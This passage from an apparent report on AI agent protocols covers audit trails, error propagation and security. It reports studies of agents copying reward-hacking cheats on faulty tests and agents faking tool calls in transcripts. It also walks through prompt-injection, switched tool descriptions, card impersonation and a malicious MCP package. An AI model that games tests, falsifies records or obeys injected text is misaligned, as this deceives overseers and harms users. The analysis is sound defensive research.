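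The spending limit in the example comes from a separate standard called Rich Authorization Requests. With it, the payment firm's software could refuse the $1,400 charge because it exceeds the $200 limit. But the standard leaves fields such as `max_amount` for each industry or company to define. If the airline called the field `limit`, the payment firm's software might ignore it.

Tobin South and colleagues, including Chan, combine several of these ideas in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent and its properties, and a third delegates specific powers from the user to the agent. A service that receives all three can check who delegated the work, to which agent and within what limits. South and colleagues also propose translating ordinary-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce and people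 can inspect. In the rebooking example, "at most $200 extra" would become a field in such a rule. The translation could be wrong, but the traveller could check the rule before any agent acted on it.

These tokens are easiest to use when one organisation runs every authorisation server. The three companies in the example probably have a server each, so the payment firm has to decide whether to trust a token that another company issued. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another IETF draft, deals with this problem for companies that have no prior agreement. A chain can also include older software that doesn't use OAuth. In May 2026, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked an IETF mailing list for guidance on what happens to a delegation chain when one step relies on a browser cookie or an API key (a fixed password for software). If the airline's agent reached the payment firm with an API key, the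 payment firm would see only the airline's account.

### One number for the whole job

A trace identifier is a code carried by every message of one job. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which engineers have long used to find slow or broken steps in websites. The travel company's agent would send this header with its request, and the airline's agent would send the second one to the payment firm:

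```
traceparent: 00-7d3e9a10c45b4f6288ab19e07f5c21d4-a1f0c93b5e7d2468-01
traceparent: 00-7d3e9a10c45b4f6288ab19e07f5c21d4-3c9be7120fd8465a-01
```

The long number identifies the job and stays the same. The shorter one identifies the sender's current step, so each company can record which step came before its own. An investigator who searches the three logs for the long number will find both task-7c2 and task-p88, which provides the link that was missing inside the airline.

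The entries also need comparable labels. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose software many companies use to collect traces, has defined standard names for an agent's identifier, a call to an agent, the use of a tool and the model involved. It recommends leaving out the text of prompts and replies by default, since they can contain private data. Unless someone changes this default, the trace will show that the travel company's agent called the airline's agent, but not that it mentioned $200.

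Tracing software was built for repairs, and an auditor can't fully rely on it. Many companies keep only a small sample of their traces to save money. Trace Context also allows a gateway at the edge of a network to replace the incoming number with a new one, to protect the company's systems from outsiders who could flood them with trace data. If the airline's gateway does this and keeps no record of the old number, the search will stop at the airline. Having the number isn't proof of authority either, since anyone who sees it can copy it. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider Trace Context a possible basis for audit records but say that it needs extra fields for identity, delegation and authorisation.

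### A log that shows later changes

The investigator also has to know whether someone edited a log after the complaint. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and any change to the data should change the code. In a hash-chained log, software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash.

Suppose the airline now keeps a fuller log with three amounts: the $200 limit its agent received, the $140 seat it found, and the $1,400 charge it requested. A toy rule can show how the hash chain works. To get each entry's hash, the airline multiplies the previous hash by 5, adds the new amount, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry has no previous hash, so the calculation uses 0 instead.

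| Entry | Original log | Hash | After changing the limit to $2,000 | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit received | 5 × 0 + 200 = 200 | 6 | 5 × 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | 60 |
| 2. Seat found | 5 × 6 + 140 = 170 | 73 | 5 × 60 + 140 = 440 | 52 |
| 3. Charge requested | 5 × 73 + 1,400 = 1,765 | 19 | 5 × 52 + 1,400 = 1,660 | 11 |

An airline employee could change the limit to $2,000 to make the $1,400 look authorised. If he leaves the hashes alone, the first one no longer matches its entry. If he recalculates all three, the log is consistent again, but its final hash is 11 instead of 19. The investigator can catch him only if somebody outside the airline has a copy of the original final hash. The airline could therefore send its latest hash to the travel company or an independent service every few minutes.

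The toy rule is too weak for real use because a limit of $297 would give the same first hash as $200. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which hashes the whole text of an entry and has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody could feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

A hash chain can't detect a missing entry or one that was false from the start. If the airline's agent never logs its charge request, the chain ends at 73 and passes every check. If the agent misread the limit as $2,000 and logged that figure on arrival, then 60, 52 and 11 are the correct hashes of a wrong record. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved those fakes without flagging them.

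Records from the other side of each exchange help with both problems. If the airline's agent had to return a signed receipt with a hash of each message it accepted, the travel company could later produce the original request and prove that the limit was $200. Estonia's X-Road gets a similar result by having both servers sign and log each exchange. Two companies could still hide a message if both left it out of their records, but one company could no longer hide it alone.

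Kühlewind and Birkholz build their design around this kind of comparison. The user's software records what the user asked for and approved, each agent records its actions and any work it passes on, and each outside service records what it did. These records share identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend storing the records separately from the agent, because an agent's own record can help with repairs but doesn't prove anything to a third party. An independent service can also issue receipts, so that a company can't later deny that a record existed. They allow a less demanding arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends copies to the agent it is dealing with, but note that this requires more trust in the companies.

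### What MCP and A2A require

MCP and A2A leave most of this to the companies that use them.

| Part | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity for each agent | Optional. A client states its own name and version, and login is optional. | Partly required. An agent that accepts work must publish an Agent Card, but signing the card is optional and the caller needs no card. |
| Token naming the person and the agent | Absent. Companies can add it through OAuth. | Absent. Companies can add it through the login method on the card. |
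| Trace identifier | Optional. MCP reserves fields for Trace Context. | Optional. Agents can use web headers or the Traceability extension. |
| Log that reveals changes | Absent | Absent |

MCP relies on OAuth when a server requires a login. It forbids the server from passing the token it receives to another service, because a token meant for one service could then give access to others. The rule is sensible, but it means the traveller's identity doesn't automatically accompany the job. The server has to obtain a new token, and MCP doesn't require that token to identify her.

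An agent that supports A2A's Traceability extension can return more than a trace number. Along with its answer, it can list the steps it took, including calls to tools and other agents, with their times and costs. The A2A project publishes the extension among its sample code, outside the core specification. The travel company gets the list only if its agent asks for it and the airline's agent supports the extension. The airline also writes the list itself, so it can leave out any step it wants to keep private.

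In April 2026 the identity company Vouched demonstrated MCPI to a W3C community group. MCPI adds agent identities, delegation credentials and audit trails to MCP. A travel company could adopt it, but tracing a charge would still depend on the airline and the payment firm adopting it too.

The IETF has been slow to take on the problem. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked it in May for a session to help set up a working group. Kühlewind argues that existing logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened but can't be joined across organisations in a standard way. The proposal would mostly extend existing standards, and its main new part would be a common format for audit records. The IETF declined the request in July, but engineers discussed the subject at a session in San Francisco in November, according to Flanagan.

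### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST began its own project in February 2026 by requesting advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked how an agent should prove that it may act on someone's behalf, how to make the agent's logs tamper-proof, and how to link its actions to a human's approval. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

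The paper includes questions about delegation from a person to an agent but doesn't discuss an agent that delegates to another, which then delegates to a third. Its first phase covers agents inside businesses and leaves untrusted outside agents for later. This is a reasonable start because a business can give all its own agents identities. Those identities would help the airline link the seat search to the charge request inside its own systems, but they wouldn't help the payment firm judge a request from an airline it has never dealt with.

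NIST's August post does address longer chains, pointing to Transaction Tokens, a draft standard that carries the details of an authorisation from one step to the next so that an agent can't pass on more power than it received. However, the draft is meant for systems within a single trusted domain, such as the airline's own network, and the job in the rebooking example leaves that domain twice. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October with principles for systems that manage agents' identities.

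### Privacy and trade secrets

Records that let an investigator trace a job could also let others track the person who requested it. Flanagan points out that an agent's instructions can reveal much more than a browsing history does. A list of airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip. The instructions might show that she has a medical condition, has a spending limit and is going to a job interview without her employer's knowledge. No single company needs all of those facts, but shared identifiers could let someone combine them.

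Joined logs could also expose the business secrets that A2A's design protects, such as which suppliers the airline uses. Even the traveller's $200 limit is sensitive, since an airline that knows she will pay $200 extra has less reason to offer her a seat for $90. The payment firm needs the limit to stop a wrong charge, so the travel company could encrypt it for that firm alone and have the airline's agent pass it on unread. But the airline's agent might then waste time on seats she would never accept.

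Flanagan notes that a service can check an agent's authority without learning whom the agent represents, which is one reply to the privacy objection. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, can already give each company a different identifier for the same person. The airline might know the traveller as traveller-381 and a hotel might know her as guest-92, so the two couldn't match their records by identifier. If every job had a new random trace number, nobody could use that number to connect her flight with next month's hospital visit. The service that issues her identifiers could still connect them, and a payment firm usually knows the name on the card.

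Each company can also keep its own log and release only the entries for one trace number when there is a dispute. The hashes the companies exchange reveal little if the software adds a random number to each entry before hashing it. Without that number, someone who knew the log's format could hash every amount from $1 to $5,000 and see which result matched. A company can also delete personal details without breaking the chain if it builds the chain from hashes of the entries and keeps those hashes.

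These measures are a fairly good answer to the objection to a central database of everyone's agent activity. The traveller could keep her trace number and give it to an investigator when she wanted a charge explained. The measures work less well when the user is causing the harm. The man who splits his search for a former partner among an airline, a hotel and a car hire firm would have three unrelated trace numbers and a different identifier at each company, and he has no reason to give any of them to an investigator.

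## Do errors spread further when agents are connected?

Shared identifiers help an investigator find where a wrong charge began, but by then the mistake has passed from one agent to another, which can happen in three ways.

An agent can accept a wrong result and build on it. If the airline's agent reports a $140 fare as $410, the travel company's agent may turn down the only flight that suits the traveller.

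Two agents can also read the same message differently. The seat search in the rebooking example specified arrival by `2026-12-11T12:00`, with no time zone. The traveller meant noon in Boston. If the search tool reads it as Lisbon time, the deadline becomes 7 a.m. in Boston, and the tool discards every flight that lands later that morning. The call is valid, and each program worked correctly given how it read the time.

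Finally, an agent can copy bad conduct. If it sees in a shared record that another agent got a fee waived by falsely claiming a medical emergency, it may start doing the same for its own customers, even though it received no false information.

### Ten steps with a 2% error rate

Suppose a job takes ten steps, and at each one the agent has a 2% chance of making an error that spoils the outcome. With no checks, about 18% of jobs go wrong.

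If a checker at each hand-off catches 80% of errors, and someone fixes them, the share of jobs that go wrong falls to about 4%. But the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent that did the work. For example, both might assume Lisbon time. If they share a blind spot for 60% of errors, the checker catches only 80% of the other 40%, which is 32% of all errors, and about 13% of jobs still go wrong.

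| Check at each hand-off | Share of errors it catches | Chance that a step passes on an error | Chance of a faulty outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% |
| Checker with no shared blind spot | 80% | 0.4% | 1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 4% |
| Checker that shares 60% of blind spots | 32% | 1.36% | 1 − 0.9864¹⁰ ≈ 13% |

These figures assume that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, that nobody corrects an error once it gets past its check, and that checkers never reject good work. Real chains will differ. For instance, if errors cluster in the hardest jobs, fewer than 18% of jobs will fail, but those jobs will contain several errors each.

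*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a more general limit from similar assumptions. If a job is split among N agents and nobody checks the parts, the whole job is at most N times as likely to fail as one agent's part. In the example, a job with ten unchecked steps fails about nine times as often as a job with one.

The same arithmetic would apply to ten clerks passing paper forms to each other. A protocol affects the results only if it changes the error rate, the quality of the checks or the number of steps.

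### Accepting a wrong result

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers put one wrong value into an agent's first tool call. The value fitted the tool's schema, which defines the fields a call may contain and their types, so a format check would not reject it. In the 376 runs where every call passed validation, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. These runs show the damage when nothing stops the error, which is worse than the average case. Each run involved a single agent using tools, so the effect doesn't require a second agent.

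Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested how well facts survive a chain of six agents. Each job began with a brief containing twelve facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. The agents took turns rewriting the whole brief, each seeing only the previous version. Zeng repeated this in five formats, from free prose to JSON with a fixed set of fields. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived all six hand-offs in every format. With a very small model, between 61% and 82% survived.

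In another part of the experiment, Zeng replaced the owner's name with a wrong one after the third hand-off. Three hand-offs later, the wrong name was still there in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often. The error did not detectably affect the other eleven facts.

The agents had little chance of correcting the name, because nothing else in the brief contradicted it and their instructions were to pass everything on. An agent might be better at correcting a wrong fare if it conflicted with another figure in the same message. Zeng also used only the small model for this part. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a format by itself can help an agent copy a fact exactly, whether or not the fact is true.

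An agent could catch such an error by going back to the source. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined teams in which each agent held information the others couldn't see. It found no case of an agent fetching a document again or repeating a query to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes reran a calculation, and other times noticed a discrepancy but did nothing. Factual claims in these teams effectively went unchecked, as in the top row of the table.

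Asking more agents may not help either. If three agents confirm a fare but all took it from the same outdated price list, the travel company has only one piece of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof by Bara that a program given only the agents' reports cannot distinguish this from three independent confirmations without information about where each agent got the fare. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how agents that reuse one another's output can spread a false statement until most of the group has adopted it and keeps repeating it.

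Engineers may be able to find the weak points in advance. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responded to faulty input to predict how far errors would spread through six arrangements of agents. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual spread, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The travel company could measure its own agent this way, but it would need the airline and the payment firm to measure theirs.

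### Teams with and without a checker

The best-known numbers on this subject come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every team had the same tools and computing budget. In an "independent" team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a "centralised" team, a lead agent divided up the work and checked the results.

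The researchers report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. It would be easy to conclude that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, but they didn't. The figures estimate how much extra computing work resulted from coordination failures. By the researchers' other measure, which compares how often teams and single agents failed at their tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates show how small the difference was:

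| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Amplification of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised team (agents debate with each other) | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid team (a lead agent plus direct contact) | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The 17.2 figure also doesn't measure errors passing between agents, because the agents in an independent team never exchanged messages. The least connected teams did worst, and in teams where agents or a lead agent checked the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. This is evidence that connection can reduce errors if the agents use it to check each other, although centralised teams didn't complete more tasks than single agents.

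Connecting agents also introduced new kinds of error. Kim, Gu and colleagues counted coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate was zero in independent teams, 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication.

The type of task mattered more than any of this. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a company at the same time. At a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. A rebooking is closer to the planning task, since the agents must find a seat before they can charge the card. All of these results concern coordination in general. The experiments did not test MCP or A2A, and they used models that are now more than a year old.

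### Models that make the same mistakes

A model is less useful for checking another if both tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

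Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If a travel company picks the two best models on the market, their errors may therefore be less independent than it expects.

The 60% that Kim, Garg and colleagues report is how often two wrong answers match, while the 60% in the arithmetic above is the share of one agent's errors that another agent would miss. The two are related, as the researchers found when they had one model grade another. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself. Agents that can look up answers may catch more errors than these models, which had to answer multiple-choice questions from memory.

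In the simplest case, an agent that checks its own work can repeat its error in the check. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 failed attempts to write engineering simulations in which the agents' own tests had missed the fault. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the calculation meant to check it shared an untested assumption or error. The simulations could still run without a problem and give plausible results.

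A second agent doesn't automatically solve this. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate tester helps only if it doesn't pick up the builder's misunderstanding, which can happen if it reads the builder's code or explanation. In the rebooking chain, a checker that sees only the airline agent's summary would see a 7 a.m. deadline and confirm that the flight met it. To find the error, it would have to see the traveller's original request.

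### Two readings of one message

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) distinguishes between answering a question incorrectly and answering a different question. If an agent is asked "Who designed this building?" and names the wrong architect, it has understood the question, and checking the reply against a reference book would expose the mistake. If it replies "an architect", it has answered a different question, but the same check would not expose the problem because the reply is true.

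The second kind of error is harder to catch in a chain because both sides may think the exchange went well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in two organisations even if they share a schema. The travel company might use "authorised" to mean that the traveller agreed to a price, while the payment firm takes it to mean that her bank approved the charge. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an example from government, in which one ministry sends another a query and the recipient's AI assistant reads it as an order, which looks almost identical in official letters.

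Older agent standards tried to prevent such mix-ups. FIPA ACL, a standard from before the era of language models, formally defined a label for each kind of message, such as a request or a statement of fact, and required agents to share a set of definitions. *The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach was hard to scale or adapt. MCP and A2A instead leave a language model to interpret what an agent or tool offers, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), so agents can cooperate without first agreeing on definitions. But as *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) points out, the protocol then can't guarantee that two agents interpret a conversation the same way.

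There is little evidence of how often errors spread between connected agents in practice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classed only 2.6% of the problems that developers reported as communication issues. These included badly formed messages and a network fault that stopped A2A agents from reaching each other. But this figure may miss errors that developers didn't notice, such as an agent misreading a deadline and booking the wrong flight without triggering an error message.

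Agents can also fail to pass on information they have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counted 1,430 recorded runs in which agents mishandled evidence or tool output. In 300 of them, an agent had a relevant result but ignored it or didn't share it with the agents that needed it.

### Copying a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents pick up bad conduct from each other. It describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly, and forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke this rule.

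When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. So an overseer can identify misconduct and still fail to stop it from spreading if other agents can read how it was done. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the file but hasn't tested whether this works.

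Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

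Copying may not explain all of the spread. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty file, so seeing honest work fail may itself encourage cheating. The effect also varied by task, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

The results also varied by model. Most of the experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did on its first attempt. The tasks and model versions differed, so neither result reliably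 shows which company's agents to trust.

Hu and colleagues began with small models that had learned to cheat in training, and found that much stronger models from other companies copied them. They also worked out when a rare cheat will become more common. Suppose each agent sees *k* pieces of earlier work that passed the tests. Let *θ* be the chance that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it passes honestly when none of them is. From one round to the next, the share of cheats among passing work is multiplied by roughly

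*R* = *kθ* / *u*

If agents see five examples, have a 10% chance of copying a cheat and solve 80% of problems honestly, *R* is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.6, and cheating dies out. If they can solve only 40% of the problems, *R* is 1.25 and cheating grows by a quarter each round. Cheating therefore spreads most easily on hard tasks, where cheats are mixed with few honest solutions. Vaid's problems were an extreme case, because no correct program could pass every test.

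In both sets of experiments, the agents read each other's code in a common file or as examples, without an agent protocol. A2A might limit this kind of copying between companies because it hides how an agent does its work. The travel company's agent would see that the airline's agent got a fee waived, but not necessarily how. Agents that share a workspace or a message board, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, have no such barrier.

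### Tests that change only the protocol

To learn how a protocol affects errors, researchers need to keep the agents the same and change only the protocol. Du, Su and colleagues (2025) come closest to doing this in *ProtocolBench*. They ran agents with the same model and instructions over A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora, a protocol for decentralised networks of agents. In one test, the agents answered questions about documents. In another, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and measured how well the group could still find answers after the agents rejoined.

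| Protocol | Document tasks completed (average) | Answer-finding rate after failures, as a share of the rate before |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 98.9% |
| ANP | 7.28 | 87.0% |
| Agora | 6.27 | 81.3% |
| ACP | 5.25 | 92.4% |

The choice of protocol affected the results. But Du and colleagues didn't plant a wrong answer and follow it through the group. They say the second test measured whether agents could still communicate, not whether their answers were right. Since all four are common protocols, the results can't show how any of them compares with private connections.

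*Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared MCP and A2A in 450 runs and found no failed runs and no figures that differed from the source data. However, the MCP version used one agent and the A2A version used five, so the study did not isolate the effect of the protocol. Sinha and colleagues compared A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol, a newer standard, but measured only speed.

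A better experiment would put the same wrong fare into the same chain of agents twice, once over private connections and once over A2A, and measure how many agents acted on it and how long it took someone to notice. Until someone runs it, both the claim that a common protocol spreads errors further and the opposite claim rest on reasoning from how connected agents behave in general.

### What a common protocol could improve

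The first argument for the protocol is that schema checks can catch some errors. If the seat-search tool's schema required a time zone, software could reject `2026-12-11T12:00` before the search began. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes calls that break a schema from valid calls that don't serve the task. A schema can block only the first kind, so it would accept a wrong fare as long as the fare was a number.

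A fixed structure may also help weaker models preserve facts. In Zeng's experiment, the small model lost about a fifth of the facts when it first converted a brief to JSON, but only another 5 percentage points over the next five hand-offs. In free prose, it lost 22 points over the same five hand-offs. But an instruction to copy every name and number exactly worked about as well as JSON, and the format made almost no difference with the strong model.

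A2A's task states could turn some errors into delays. An airline agent that notices the missing time zone can mark the task as needing input and wait, instead of guessing. If the search fails, it can report the failure so that nobody charges the card for a seat that doesn't exist. These states help only if the agent recognises the problem, and an agent that has misread a deadline won't.

The most promising benefit may be easier independent checking. The travel company could send the same request to agents from several makers and compare the answers, without building a separate link to each. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews the evidence from software, where this approach partly works. In one experiment, a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models improved reliability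 by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been fully independent.

Checkers also have drawbacks. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions. A travel company that paused every disputed booking might lose seats while it waited.

Suppose a checker from another maker shares 30% of the first agent's blind spots instead of 60%. It would catch 56% of errors, and the chance of a faulty outcome over ten steps would fall from 13% to about 8%. But a protocol that makes it easier to add a checker also makes it easier to add more agents to the chain. If the travel company's jobs grew from ten steps to 16, the chance of a faulty outcome would return to 13%, even with the better checker.

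## Does a common protocol make agents easier to attack?

An attacker can send a false fare or a harmful instruction along the same connections that carry accidental errors. If companies have 20 agents and 30 tools, engineers writing custom code may have to build up to 600 connectors, one for each pair (20 × 30). With a common protocol, they need only 50 implementations, one for each agent and each tool (20 + 30). *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the need for so many custom connectors as the problem that MCP addresses.

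A security team then has a twelfth as many pieces of code to inspect. But companies rarely build every possible connector. If a company builds only the 90 it needs, the other 510 pairs can't exchange messages. With a common protocol, any of the 600 pairs may be able to connect unless someone blocks it.

With a common protocol, a flaw also exposes more pairs of agents. Suppose each piece of connecting code has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw on either side of a connection exposes the pair.

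| Arrangement | Expected flaws | Expected number of exposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 600 custom connectors | 600 × 0.02 = 12 | 12 |
| 50 separate implementations of a protocol | 50 × 0.02 = 1 | 600 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 24 |
| One library that all 50 systems use | 0.02 | 600 × 0.02 = 12 |

The protocol reduces the expected number of flaws from 12 to 1 but doubles the expected number of exposed pairs, from 12 to about 24, because a flaw in one agent's code affects its links to all 30 tools. If engineers use the time they save to halve the chance of a flaw, the expected number of exposed pairs falls back to 12. A shared library has the same average as custom connectors, but with a 98% chance that no pair is exposed and a 2% chance that all 600 are. Change Healthcare's shutdown similarly affected hospitals across the United States at once.

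### Where the weaknesses come from

Prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to give an agent orders through text the attacker controls, may be the hardest weakness to fix. A language model reads tool descriptions and results in the same stream of text as its user's instructions, and it can't reliably tell which sentences to obey.

The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation to avoid suspicion, then switched to one that manipulated the agent into revealing the user's messages. The main cause is the language model, but MCP contributes by letting a server change its description after the user has approved it. Many host applications don't ask the user to approve the change.

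An attacker can also impersonate a company. If someone breaks into the airline's website and replaces an unsigned Agent Card, the travel company's agent may send passenger details to the attacker. This weakness comes from the protocol, which makes signing optional. A signature would let the travel company detect the replacement if it already knew the airline's key.

But a signature shows only who published a card. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A has no way to verify an agent's skills. An agent could advertise visa advice, collect passport numbers and return invented answers without breaking any of the protocol's rules.

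Few public cards look malicious so far. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers read them all and rated 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card contained a message to other agents that its own agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for cryptocurrency analysis, which is closer to pushy advertising than to theft. The reviewers judged only the text, though, so they would have missed a card whose false claims were convincing.

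AI models could do some of this reviewing. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 39 cards, including 25 of the 28 that the reviewers distrusted. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the harmless cards, so a company that relied on it would turn away about 129 agents unnecessarily.

An agent can also misuse someone else's authority, often because an attacker has tricked it. In an example from the NSA, users gave an MCP server for GitHub access to all their projects, so a malicious tool could read private code and publish it. The fault was mainly in the implementation. Giving the server access to only one project would have limited the damage even if the model had been fooled.

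Lotfi and colleagues found two problems of this kind in A2A's own rules. One concerns the context identifier, which groups related tasks. A2A requires agents to check who may see a task but has no such rule for a context. If another customer of the airline's agent learned the traveller's context identifier, they could start a task under it and get an answer that drew on her earlier messages.

The other problem arises when an agent far down a chain needs a login. The request that reaches the traveller doesn't show which agent needs the login or why, and a dishonest agent along the way could keep the credential she supplies.

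These two problems are among 11 that Lotfi and colleagues identified. With the help of AI models, they turned the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions and searched it for attacks, assuming that every company followed every recommendation and turned on every optional safeguard. Experts confirmed 11 of the 16 candidate attacks. The researchers haven't yet reproduced the attacks on running agents, but they reported the two most serious to A2A's steering committee and are working with it on changes.

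Finally, attackers can compromise the packages that developers install. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security found that a package called postmark-mcp secretly copied an outside address on every email an agent sent. The first 15 versions had been harmless. This weakness comes from how developers choose and update software, and it would exist without MCP. The NSA describes a related problem in which some programs choose unpredictably between tools with similar names, so an attacker's tool can replace the real one.

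| Weakness | Protocol | Implementation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Lets servers change descriptions after approval | Host doesn't ask the user again | **Main cause:** confuses text with instructions |
| Impersonation | **Main cause:** signing is optional | Client doesn't check signatures | Believes what a card claims |
| Misused authority | **Main cause in A2A:** no owner for contexts, no identity along the chain | **Main cause in the GitHub case:** permissions too broad | Can be tricked into using its access |
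| Compromised packages | Lets one package work with many agents | **Main cause:** unchecked installs and updates | Little part |

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 26 risks in MCP by source and attributes only three to the protocol's design: missing authentication, weak session handling and token forwarding. The paper attributes hostile tool descriptions to malicious developers, but these attacks also depend on a model that follows the description and a host that doesn't check it.

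### Documented flaws and incidents

The best-documented cases from 2025 involve MCP.

| Case | What went wrong | Scale | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, before version 0.14.1 | Crafted messages could run commands on a developer's computer | Anthropic's own tool for testing servers | Reported in April 2025, repaired in June |
| mcp-remote, versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | A hostile server could run commands on a user's computer | More than 437,000 downloads | Version 0.1.16, June 2025 |
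| Asana's MCP server | Customers could see some of each other's data | About 1,000 customers | Launched on 1 May 2025, flaw found on 4 June, offline until 17 June |
| postmark-mcp, version 1.0.16 | Copied emails to an outsider | About 1,500 downloads a week | Developer removed the package in September 2025 |
| A company's customer database | No login on a server meant for internal use | More than 5,000 records | Researchers reported it to the owner |

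Only the postmark-mcp case involved a known attacker. Removing the package from the public library didn't uninstall it, so it could go on leaking email from anyone who already had it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the database case, in which the records included customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

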